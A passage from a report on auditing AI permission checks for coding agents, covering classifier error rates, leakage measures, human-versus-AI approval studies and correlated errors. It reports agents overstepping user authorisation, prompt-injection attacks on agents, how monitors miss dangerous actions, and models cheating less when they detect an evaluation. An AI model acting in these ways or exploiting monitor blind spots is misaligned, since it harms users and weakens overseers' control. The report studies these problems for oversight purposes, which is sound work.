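The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the 160 correct grades, so the AI is 80% accurate. The 8 requests to the right of the diagonal are over-grants, and the 32 to the left are under-grants. Another configuration could make 32 over-grants and 8 under-grants and also be 80% accurate. The company would hear about under-grants from impatient staff, but it might not learn of over-grants until something had gone wrong.

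Each rate counts only the requests where that error is possible. The over-grant rate excludes requests that deserve a 4, the highest grade, and is 8 in 160, or 5%. The under-grant rate excludes requests that deserve a 0, the lowest, and is 32 in 180, or about 18%.

Each column shows the requests that the AI gave the same grade. Of the 36 requests it gave a 4, 2 deserved less. A manager who wants to know how far to trust a 4 needs this figure, but it changes with the mix of requests even if the AI grades the same way.

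Some of the eight over-grants are worse than others. Suppose the company gives 1 penalty point for wrongly going from level 0 to 1, or from 1 to 2. Going from 2 to 3 adds 5 points, because nobody sees the action beforehand, and going from 3 to 4 adds 10, because nobody checks it afterwards either. The penalty for a jump over several levels is the sum of the penalties for each step.

| Over-grant | Number | Points each | Points |
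|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | | 39 |

The two undeserved 4s make up a quarter of the over-grants but 64% of the points. The points reflect only the loss of human checking. An undeserved 4 on a payment is worse than one on temporary files, so the company could multiply the points for each over-grant by a second weight for the harm the action could do. Because these weights are a matter of opinion, the company should set them before it sees the results and also publish the unweighted counts.

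### Who sets the reference grades?

Any mistake in the reference grades carries over into the error table. Noyan's July 2026 dataset shows how much this can matter. An expert checked the language model's labels for 60 of the 600 tasks, which gave 688 yes-or-no decisions to compare. The expert then reviewed 20 disagreements.

| The model's errors | Against the expert's first labels | Against the labels after review |
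|---|---|---|
| Over-grants | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Under-grants | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Over-grants, weighted by risk | 15.0 | 2.0 |

The model's labels were the same in both columns, so the change does not reflect an improvement in the model. The expert judged that the humans were wrong in 10 of the 20 disagreements and the model in 8, and set 2 aside as ambiguous. The percentages are consistent with about seven over-grants before the review and one after it, so revised judgments on about six permissions removed most of the apparent risk.

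The expert's first pass was blind. In the second, the expert read the model's justification before ruling on each dispute, and a fluent justification can persuade an expert even when it is wrong.

The review was also biased towards the model because it covered only disagreements. If the expert and the model had made the same mistake, nobody rechecked that decision. A ruling could keep a label, drop it or move it towards the model's answer, but not away from it, so some of the improvement was bound to happen. A fairer review would include decisions on which the two had agreed, hide which answer came from the model, and use a second expert.

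Noyan also had the model rate the sensitivity of each task's data as low, medium or high. This graded decision went much worse. The expert and the model agreed on only 60% of tasks, mostly because neither had a clear standard for "medium", and the expert's label was chosen in 17 of the 24 disputes. Noyan left these ratings out of the results. A scale from 0 to 4 has three middle levels, so the company is likely to have similar trouble unless it defines each level by something concrete, such as who sees the action and when.

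### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's classifier in March 2026, when it ran on the model Sonnet 4.6. They come from three sets of actions:

| | Acceptable actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (1,000 synthetic actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
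| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 came from ordinary use of Claude Code by Anthropic's employees. The 52 were "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The 1,000 were artificial attempts to send sensitive data out.

The second stage reviews only what the first has blocked, so adding it can only lower the false-positive rate and raise the false-negative rate, or leave them unchanged. In this case, it nearly eliminated needless blocks but more than doubled the number of dangerous actions let through.

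Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but 52 actions are too few to pin it down. Wilson's formula gives a rough 95% interval for a rate p observed in n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

Nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The published rates may also be averages over several runs. A single run could not have produced the first stage's 6.6%, because three misses in 52 are 5.8% and four are 7.7%. Averaging reduces some of the variation between runs on the same cases, but it adds no new cases, so it does little to narrow the range.

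Anthropic drew the 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, much as a company's log lacks the outcomes of refused requests. The classifier may do better or worse on these unnoticed actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly detected that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as overwriting history or deleting something. It erred by treating evidence of some approval, such as a vague request to clean up or earlier consent to a similar action, as consent to this particular action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

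An audit is more useful when its test cases keep the action the same and vary the user's request, from naming the action to naming only a goal. For example, if the action is deleting forty snapshots, the grade should be higher after "delete these forty snapshots" than after "free up some space". A set of obviously destructive commands would mostly measure whether the AI can recognise destruction, which it usually can.

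Anthropic has changed the classifier since March. Its August announcement describes tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agents do unprompted. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A net improvement can include new errors, which the company should examine one by one.

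### When danger is rare

Suppose a check with auto mode's March error rates reviews 100,000 actions by a company's agents, and 100 of those actions are dangerous. The base rate, or share of actions that are dangerous, is then 1 in 1,000.

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 99,500 | 400 | 99,900 |
| Total | 99,517 | 483 | 100,000 |

Only about 1 in 5,900 allowed actions is dangerous, but that is still 17 actions. Given the interval of 9% to 30%, the number could be anywhere from 9 to 30. Only 83 of the 483 blocks stopped something dangerous, so someone who reviewed the blocked actions would find about five in six were fine and might conclude that the check was useless.

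Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here. The check makes 417 errors and is 99.6% accurate, but a check that allowed everything would make only 100 errors and be 99.9% accurate.

In the same example, the first stage alone would block about 8,500 acceptable actions and let about 7 dangerous ones through. Adding the second stage would release roughly 8,100 of these acceptable actions but let through about 10 more dangerous ones. That is around 780 acceptable actions released for each additional dangerous one. A company that considers one dangerous action worse than 780 needless blocks should prefer the first stage alone.

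Most companies would probably find it unbearable to have 8.5% of acceptable actions blocked, though. At that rate, a session would reach twenty needless blocks, and so pause for the user, after about 235 acceptable actions, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%. A single needless block is less disruptive than it sounds, because according to Anthropic the agent usually reconsiders and finds another way to do the job.

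### Why one test found 17% and another 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The test used 128 prompts covering four kinds of systems work. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which things the agent should act on, how far the effects could spread or how risky the job was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those it should have blocked (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

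This does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues note, because Anthropic took its cases from real sessions, while Ji and colleagues made theirs ambiguous on purpose. The classifier also never reviewed 36.8% of the actions, because auto mode is designed not to send it actions of that kind. Those actions count as misses for the system as a whole, but they can't be used to measure the classifier's judgment.

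The limits on what the classifier was assigned to review explain only a small part of the gap between 17% and 81%. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. Most of the gap must therefore come from the cases, or from how the researchers decided which actions were dangerous.

On those 160 actions, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. Reasonable people disagree about ambiguous requests, though, so some of the apparent errors may be legitimate discretion that a single reference answer can't represent. It would help to know how often several experienced engineers agree with one another on the same 253 actions.

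Neither figure is the miss rate a company should expect. That depends on how often its own staff write ambiguous requests. If one dangerous action in ten resembled those in the April test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the miss rate would be:

0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81% = 23.4%

An auditor should report miss rates separately for clear and ambiguous requests, so that each team can calculate the overall rate for its own mix of the two.

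Some errors come from missing information more than from poor judgment. The same clean-up command can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another, and a check that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but harmless effects. A check can't score well by blocking everything, because it would also wrongly block every safe twin.

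Harm occurred in at least 35.3% of the dangerous tasks with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Wu and colleagues' system first runs the command in an isolated copy and shows the effects to the AI that decides. With it, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the system blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The researchers designed the tasks so that only the effects differed, which favours a system that checks effects. The isolated copy can't undo anything sent outside it, such as an email, so the system cuts off outside network access during the trial run. Even so, a company whose grader has a high error rate should find out what information the grader had before replacing the model.

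### What a grant leaves open

An error rate calculated from agents' logged actions depends on what those agents tried to do. If an agent never tries to delete another team's snapshots, the log won't show whether the AI would have allowed it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this hidden permission by testing the AI's permission check on actions that a task does not need.

They start from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In one task, an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment to 1,200. The agent needs to read the notice, find the payment and change it. It doesn't need to look up the account balance, and it certainly doesn't need to redirect a different payment to a stranger. Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests like these from 97 tasks. Each unneeded action has a weight that depends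 on whether anyone can undo it and whom it affects:

| Unneeded action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible, affects someone else | 3 |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 |
| Irreversible, affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

The main score is called over-privilege leakage:

leakage = total weight of the unneeded actions allowed ÷ total weight of all the unneeded actions tested

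Suppose the company tests the snapshot request with one unneeded action of each type, for a total weight of 40. If the grant also lets the agent list another project's files (weight 1) and delete its own latest backup (weight 9), leakage is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If the only unneeded action it allows is deleting another team's snapshot (weight 27), leakage is higher, at 27 ÷ 40, or 67.5%, despite there being one such action instead of two.

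A check that refuses everything has no leakage, so Sharma and colleagues also measure the share of necessary actions that each check allows. They couldn't calculate this share for auto mode, but they compared how many tasks agents completed with and without each check. The four systems in the table other than auto mode are research designs, and Sonnet 5 made the decisions in all five.

| Check | How it decides | Leakage | Change in tasks completed |
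|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Judges each action | 0.30 | −3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | Judges each action | 0.08 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 0.09 | −21.6 points |
| Progent | Writes a policy for each task and updates it | 0.10 | No change |
| AC4A | Writes a policy once for each task | 0.11 | −35.1 points |

The 95% interval for auto mode runs from 0.26 to 0.34. A simple list that allowed the right tools with any settings would score 0.36, so auto mode was only slightly tighter. Progent's result suggests that permissions don't have to be this loose for work to get done.

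A good objection to this comparison is that auto mode is meant to stop harmful actions, not to limit an agent to the bare minimum, so a needless look at a bank balance is a mistake only by Ajar's standard. Auto mode's leakage rises from 0.30 to 0.54 when all unneeded actions are counted equally, so much of what it leaves open is fairly harmless. But it also allowed some of the most serious actions. It would have permitted the steps needed for 74 of the 581 planted attacks it faced in AgentDojo.

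AgentDojo's automatic checks confirm only 27% of the measure's reference grades, and the other 73% rest on rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote. They also scored auto mode only on the actions its agent could be persuaded to attempt, and presented each action without any earlier ones. When they tried five alternative sets of weights, the order of the systems stayed broadly the same as long as worse harms kept higher weights. Auto mode scored 0.301, 0.309 and 0.303 in three runs, although 4% to 5% of its individual verdicts differed between runs.

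For graded permissions, measuring leakage is most useful at levels 3 and 4, where the agent acts before anyone reviews the action. For each request granted one of these levels, the company could list a few actions that the grant permits but the task doesn't require, and have an engineer weigh them. A grant with high leakage may be too broad even if the agent has never misused it.

### When a test finds no errors

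Sooner or later an audit finds no over-grants at all. That doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The auditor looks for the highest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, because anything higher would probably have shown itself:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

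p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 risky requests get an undeserved 4, the company needs to test about 3,000 risky requests without a failure. If only 1 in 1,000 live requests is risky, collecting that many would take about three million live requests, so auditors usually write dangerous cases themselves. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

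This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. In another test that Anthropic reported in August, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read. It tried each one 10 times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running auto mode. If all 720 were independent, the upper limit would be 3 ÷ 720, or 0.4%. But an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If the ten repeats always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The right limit is probably somewhere between the two.

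Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older model, and someone who refined them against the current one might succeed more often. Similarly, the company's grader made no errors on 3,000 deletions, but we can't use that result to put a limit on its error rate for payments.

### Models that recognise a test

All these figures rest on the assumption that the AI treats a test case as it would a real one, and that assumption is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

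A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for reporting too little about whether noticing a test changes behavior. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers with access to the model's internal workings linked its recognition of a test to a specific choice. But cheema points out that this figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse.

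There is some evidence that AI systems behave better under test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task measured behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and tested one such line on one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

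OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work with Codex, its coding agent. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

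The models' success seems to have depended partly on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they then mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Although the test cases only roughly matched the real ones, an auditor can't simply assume that a test overstates the model's performance and add a safety margin. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so a test may rank two configurations correctly even if both error rates are inaccurate.

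These experiments involved agents doing tasks, and a permission grader may respond differently. The company can measure the effect by having the AI grade a set of real requests twice, once as they arrived and once with a sentence saying that they are part of an audit. Each version needs enough reruns to allow for occasion noise. If the added sentence changes the grades, error rates from artificial cases need a warning. Unchanged grades don't rule out an effect, because the AI may have recognised the replayed requests as a test without being told.

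Random human audits of live requests avoid the problem, because the AI can't tell which requests people will pick. A random sample of 1,000 is large enough to measure under-grants, but it might contain only one dangerous request, which makes it nearly useless for measuring how often the AI allows something dangerous. To measure that, the company still needs to write its own cases and make them as realistic as it can.

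## Does the AI decide better than the people it replaces?

Suppose the company's AI wrongly grants 10% of risky requests. That is a big improvement if a tired engineer used to approve nearly all of them, but it is worse if a database specialist used to read each one and wrongly granted only 3%. If the agents used to run with no checks at all, even a poor check will prevent some harm. The auditor can't tell from the 10% alone whether the AI is an improvement, and also needs to know how well people did the same job.

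How careful people are in general is a poor guide to how carefully they approve particular actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of this group also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developers were describing their own habits, and some may have been reluctant to admit carelessness.

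### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly compared people with auto mode's classifier in research it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

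The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
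| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 137 commands that both caught add equally to both scores, and the 110 that both missed add nothing to either. The whole difference between the scores therefore comes from the 806 commands on which they disagreed:

(800 − 6) ÷ 1,053 = 75.4 percentage points

If the testers and the classifier were equally good, those 806 should split roughly in half, and a split of 800 to 6 would almost never happen by chance.

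The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, misses would have fallen only from 116 to 110. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check was most needed.

People also did worse later in the sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fall seems to come from the number of prompts, whereas the order effects among asylum judges came from the previous case. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them reaches the fiftieth sooner, which may explain part of the fall.

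### How far the result stretches

The testers may have approved commands that they would refuse at work, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose if a command wrecked the test environment. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated probably made them more careful. Some evidence also suggests that high stakes don't make people careful. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

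Developers protecting their own systems would need to catch dangerous commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did just to match the classifier, and more often than that for the objection to reverse the result.

A more serious limit is that all the planted commands were clearly dangerous. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, it allowed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. No published study has tested people on those actions, so we don't know whether people would do better.

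Some harmful commands also look harmless. Among the existing checks that Wu and colleagues tested, the lowest rate of harm was 14.8% on the SABER benchmark, but more than twice that on tasks where the harm was hidden inside the tools a command calls. People who see only the command have the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The programmer Simon Willison raised a similar worry about auto mode in August 2026, describing a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks.

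The published results also leave out needless refusals of acceptable commands, and Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of different commands in the test. If the vendor had drawn them from a list of 20, the classifier's score would depend on those 20 commands, even though the testers' score would still come from 1,053 people.

Finally, the 13.6% result applies to people responding to a particular kind of prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) distinguishes prompts with only the question "Allow this action?", prompts that show the raw command, as Claude Code does by default, and prompts that also explain the risk. A company could find that its staff do much better when the prompt includes an explanation such as "this deletes 40 snapshots, 11 of which have no recorded owner".

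### What users do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one action in 1,000 were dangerous.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar check, called Auto-review. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that agents asked to take outside their sandbox, the isolated area where they can work freely. That rate is higher than the human one, but it is equally weak evidence of how well the check works. OpenAI calculated it from requests that users had approved, to measure how seldom Auto-review gets in the way. The method is reasonable for that purpose, but it measures safety poorly, because a check scores worse for refusing something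 the user wrongly approved. OpenAI tests safety separately, on partly synthetic cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with users' rejection of 39% of plans. So people will push back when Claude Code shows them something they can judge. But the gap between rejection rates of 3% and 39% is suggestive at best. A developer may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and a command such as listing the files in a folder gives them little to object to.

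The settings files are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 1 percentage point a week. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

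For many users, then, the classifier doesn't replace a human reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports involved both).

The August change of default may not have reached these people, though. Anthropic kept the setting of anyone who had already chosen one, and at most asked them once whether they wanted to switch. It automatically moved only users who had never chosen a default, and some of them may have been reading their prompts.

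People can also supervise an agent without waiting for a prompt. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Anthropic's experiment measured only responses to prompts. If auto mode encourages people to leave an agent running for hours, they may watch it less, and a comparison of approvals would not show that.

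### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, drawn from those its safety pipeline had flagged for review and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, an action the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm rated 7 or higher, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

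These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the pipeline also flags those in which the classifier stopped something. The rates could equally understate auto mode's advantage, and finding out whether they are skewed in either direction requires the number of unflagged sessions.

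Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more of the high-stakes work, and they would show more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at stopping it. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives each one more chances to cause harm and makes their lower rate of harm more impressive.

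Using a model to rate the harm is another weakness. If it has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will miss some of the harm that the classifier let through. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also ran or commissioned all of these studies. It chose which comparisons to make and which counts to publish, though that is no reason to think the numbers are wrong.

The narrow finding that the classifier does far better on plainly dangerous commands than people clicking through a stream of prompts holds up best against these objections. The data on real sessions also favor the classifier, but the figure of "more than twice as often" could be far off. None of the evidence compares the classifier with an engineer who has the time and information to read each request properly. A company that already has such an engineer should run its own paired test before replacing them.

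### Are models less noisy than people?

An AI that makes as many mistakes as the people it replaces might still be worth having if it treated similar cases more consistently. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people with three older models in an auction game. Each seller set a minimum price between 0 and 100 in every one of 60 rounds. The standard deviation of the prices was 23 for people and between 8 and 12 for the models, although both made about the same profit. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the models' results correlated above 0.99 with the originals. Some of the human variation may have been deliberate, since sellers differ in how much risk they like and may try new prices as they learn.

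*Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, Nanyang Technological University's summary of the study, adds that the models often reacted more sharply than people to small changes in the situation.

The choice of configuration can matter even more. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested models rating people's symptoms in different configurations, varying the model, the instructions and the answer format. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, where a low value means that ratings depend more on these choices than on the person. A single configuration scored 0.11. Averaging ratings across all configurations raised this to 0.53, or to 0.82 if only the ranking of people mattered.

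A model may also copy inconsistency from human practice. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) found that experts' decisions about people with neurodevelopmental disorders were not significantly related to the same experts' ratings of how well those people functioned. The models' decisions and ratings were not significantly related either.

When a company replaces 20 human approvers with one AI, much of the gain in consistency comes from having one grader instead of 20. The level noise and pattern noise between graders disappear, as they would if one person handled every request. However, any quirk of the chosen AI configuration then affects everyone.

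### One mistake repeated a million times

Suppose 100 similar risky requests arrive in a month, and any grader has a 10% chance of wrongly granting each one. On average there will be 10 wrong grants, whoever decides. How far a bad month can stray from that average depends on ρ, the correlation between mistakes on any two requests. With n requests and an error rate of p:

variance of the number of mistakes = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

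| How the mistakes are related | ρ | Average mistakes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, as with many independent people | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Slightly related | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| All or nothing, as with one AI that has a blind spot | 1 | 10 | 30 |

In the last row, the AI gets either all 100 requests of this type right or all 100 wrong. Even with a small correlation of ρ = 0.1, the average error over a million decisions varies as much as it would over 10 independent ones.

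*150 claude agents same data different results*, a blog summary of a research paper, reports that when asked whether a market was efficient, every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same type of measure, while 87% of those running Sonnet 4.6 chose a different one. Running more copies of Opus would have given almost no information about whether its choice was sensible.

Varied reviewers have an advantage here even if each is weak. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 5% of the commands that the classifier had allowed. If 20 people each independently had a 5% chance of refusing a dangerous command, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one refused it and could warn the others. An AI that consistently missed the danger would allow the command all 20 times, and an agent that discovered this could keep exploiting it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a general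 version of this argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). They showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately but leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would, because everyone who uses the rule makes the same mistakes.

People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, since a vague prompt can mislead a whole office. And once the company finds a mistake that the AI repeats, a single correction may fix it everywhere, whereas 20 people would each have to change a habit.

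Using a second AI from another developer should help, but perhaps not much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself. Two forecasters who always say "about 50%" will both be too high whenever the event doesn't happen and too low whenever it does, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly even if they share no data or methods. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often we assume independent models would agree, and on which models and questions are chosen. For permissions, a simpler and more useful figure is the share of dangerous requests allowed by the first AI that the second one blocks.

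### When people and AI decide together

A company might keep a person in charge and have the AI recommend a level. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a relevant experiment, though it didn't involve permissions. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices about method, each with two defensible options, and then a final recommendation. For each of these, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

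*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that the analysts followed the agent on 86% of choices about method, where chance would give 50%. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 54% recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured this, and 36% when it didn't.

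This resembles a choice between level 2 and level 3 for the snapshot request, where a sensible person could accept either. The study suggests that a person who approves the AI's recommendation is not providing an independent second opinion. However, it doesn't show that experts would accept a clear mistake by an AI, and the researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences. If people accept 95% of the AI's grades, the grades may be good or the AI may have persuaded them, and their written reasons may not reveal which.

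凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers suggest having the agent either present the strongest case for both options or ask for the person's view before giving its own. Asking first may not be enough. Mediafax reports that 60% of analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

The company can have the person record a grade before seeing the AI's, and keep that original grade on record even if the person later changes their mind. This takes more effort than clicking "approve", so the company could ask for it only on requests it randomly picks for human audits. Giving each person only a few at a time makes their attention less likely to fade as the testers' did.

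## How should permissions be widened so that the decisions can be audited?

So far the company's AI has decided requests one at a time. Eventually somebody will propose a standing grant, which also covers future requests. For example, it might let the release team's agent delete its own project's snapshots at level 3, starting Monday. A mistake in a standing grant repeats until someone withdraws the grant. But a company makes far fewer standing grants than single decisions, so people have time to write down their reasons and auditors have time to read them. Hospitals and courts had to widen permissions and limit discretion long before software companies did.

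### Entrusting trainee doctors

A teaching hospital has to decide when a trainee may work with less supervision. Ten Cate (2005), in *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training*, proposed deciding this separately for each activity, such as admitting a patient or inserting a chest drain. The scale that developed from the proposal has five levels:

| Level | What the trainee may do | Nearest permission level |
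|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | 0 |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | 2 |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor close at hand | 3 |
| 4 | Act without supervision | 4 |
| 5 | Supervise others | None |

By this scale, a company that lets an AI decide what other agents may do has put it straight into level 5.

Medical educators also distinguish ad hoc decisions from summative ones. A supervisor makes an ad hoc decision by letting a trainee handle one patient tonight, and that permission lapses in the morning. A summative decision, in which a committee certifies the trainee for all such patients, should rest on many observations by different people.

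The wording of a scale can affect how reliable and how lenient the scores are. *Can I leave the theatre?* (Weller and colleagues, 2014) analysed 338 assessments in which supervisors scored trainee anaesthetists conventionally and also recorded how closely each trainee needed supervising. The scores based on supervision were much more reliable and less lenient, and they identified trainees who were performing below expectations. Supervisors decide every day whether they can leave the room, so they already knew how to judge how much supervision a trainee needed.

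Assessors miss many errors, even with a checklist. Noel and colleagues (1992), in *How Well Do Internal Medicine Faculty Members Evaluate the Clinical Skills of Residents?*, showed senior doctors a scripted video of a marginal performance. The doctors caught about a third of the errors without a checklist and nearly two-thirds with one. Yet about two-thirds of the doctors rated the performance satisfactory or better, so two picked at random would disagree on whether it was satisfactory about 44% of the time.

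The number of observations a committee needs depends on how reliable a single one is. If r is the reliability of one rating, the average of n independent ratings has a reliability of:

R = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

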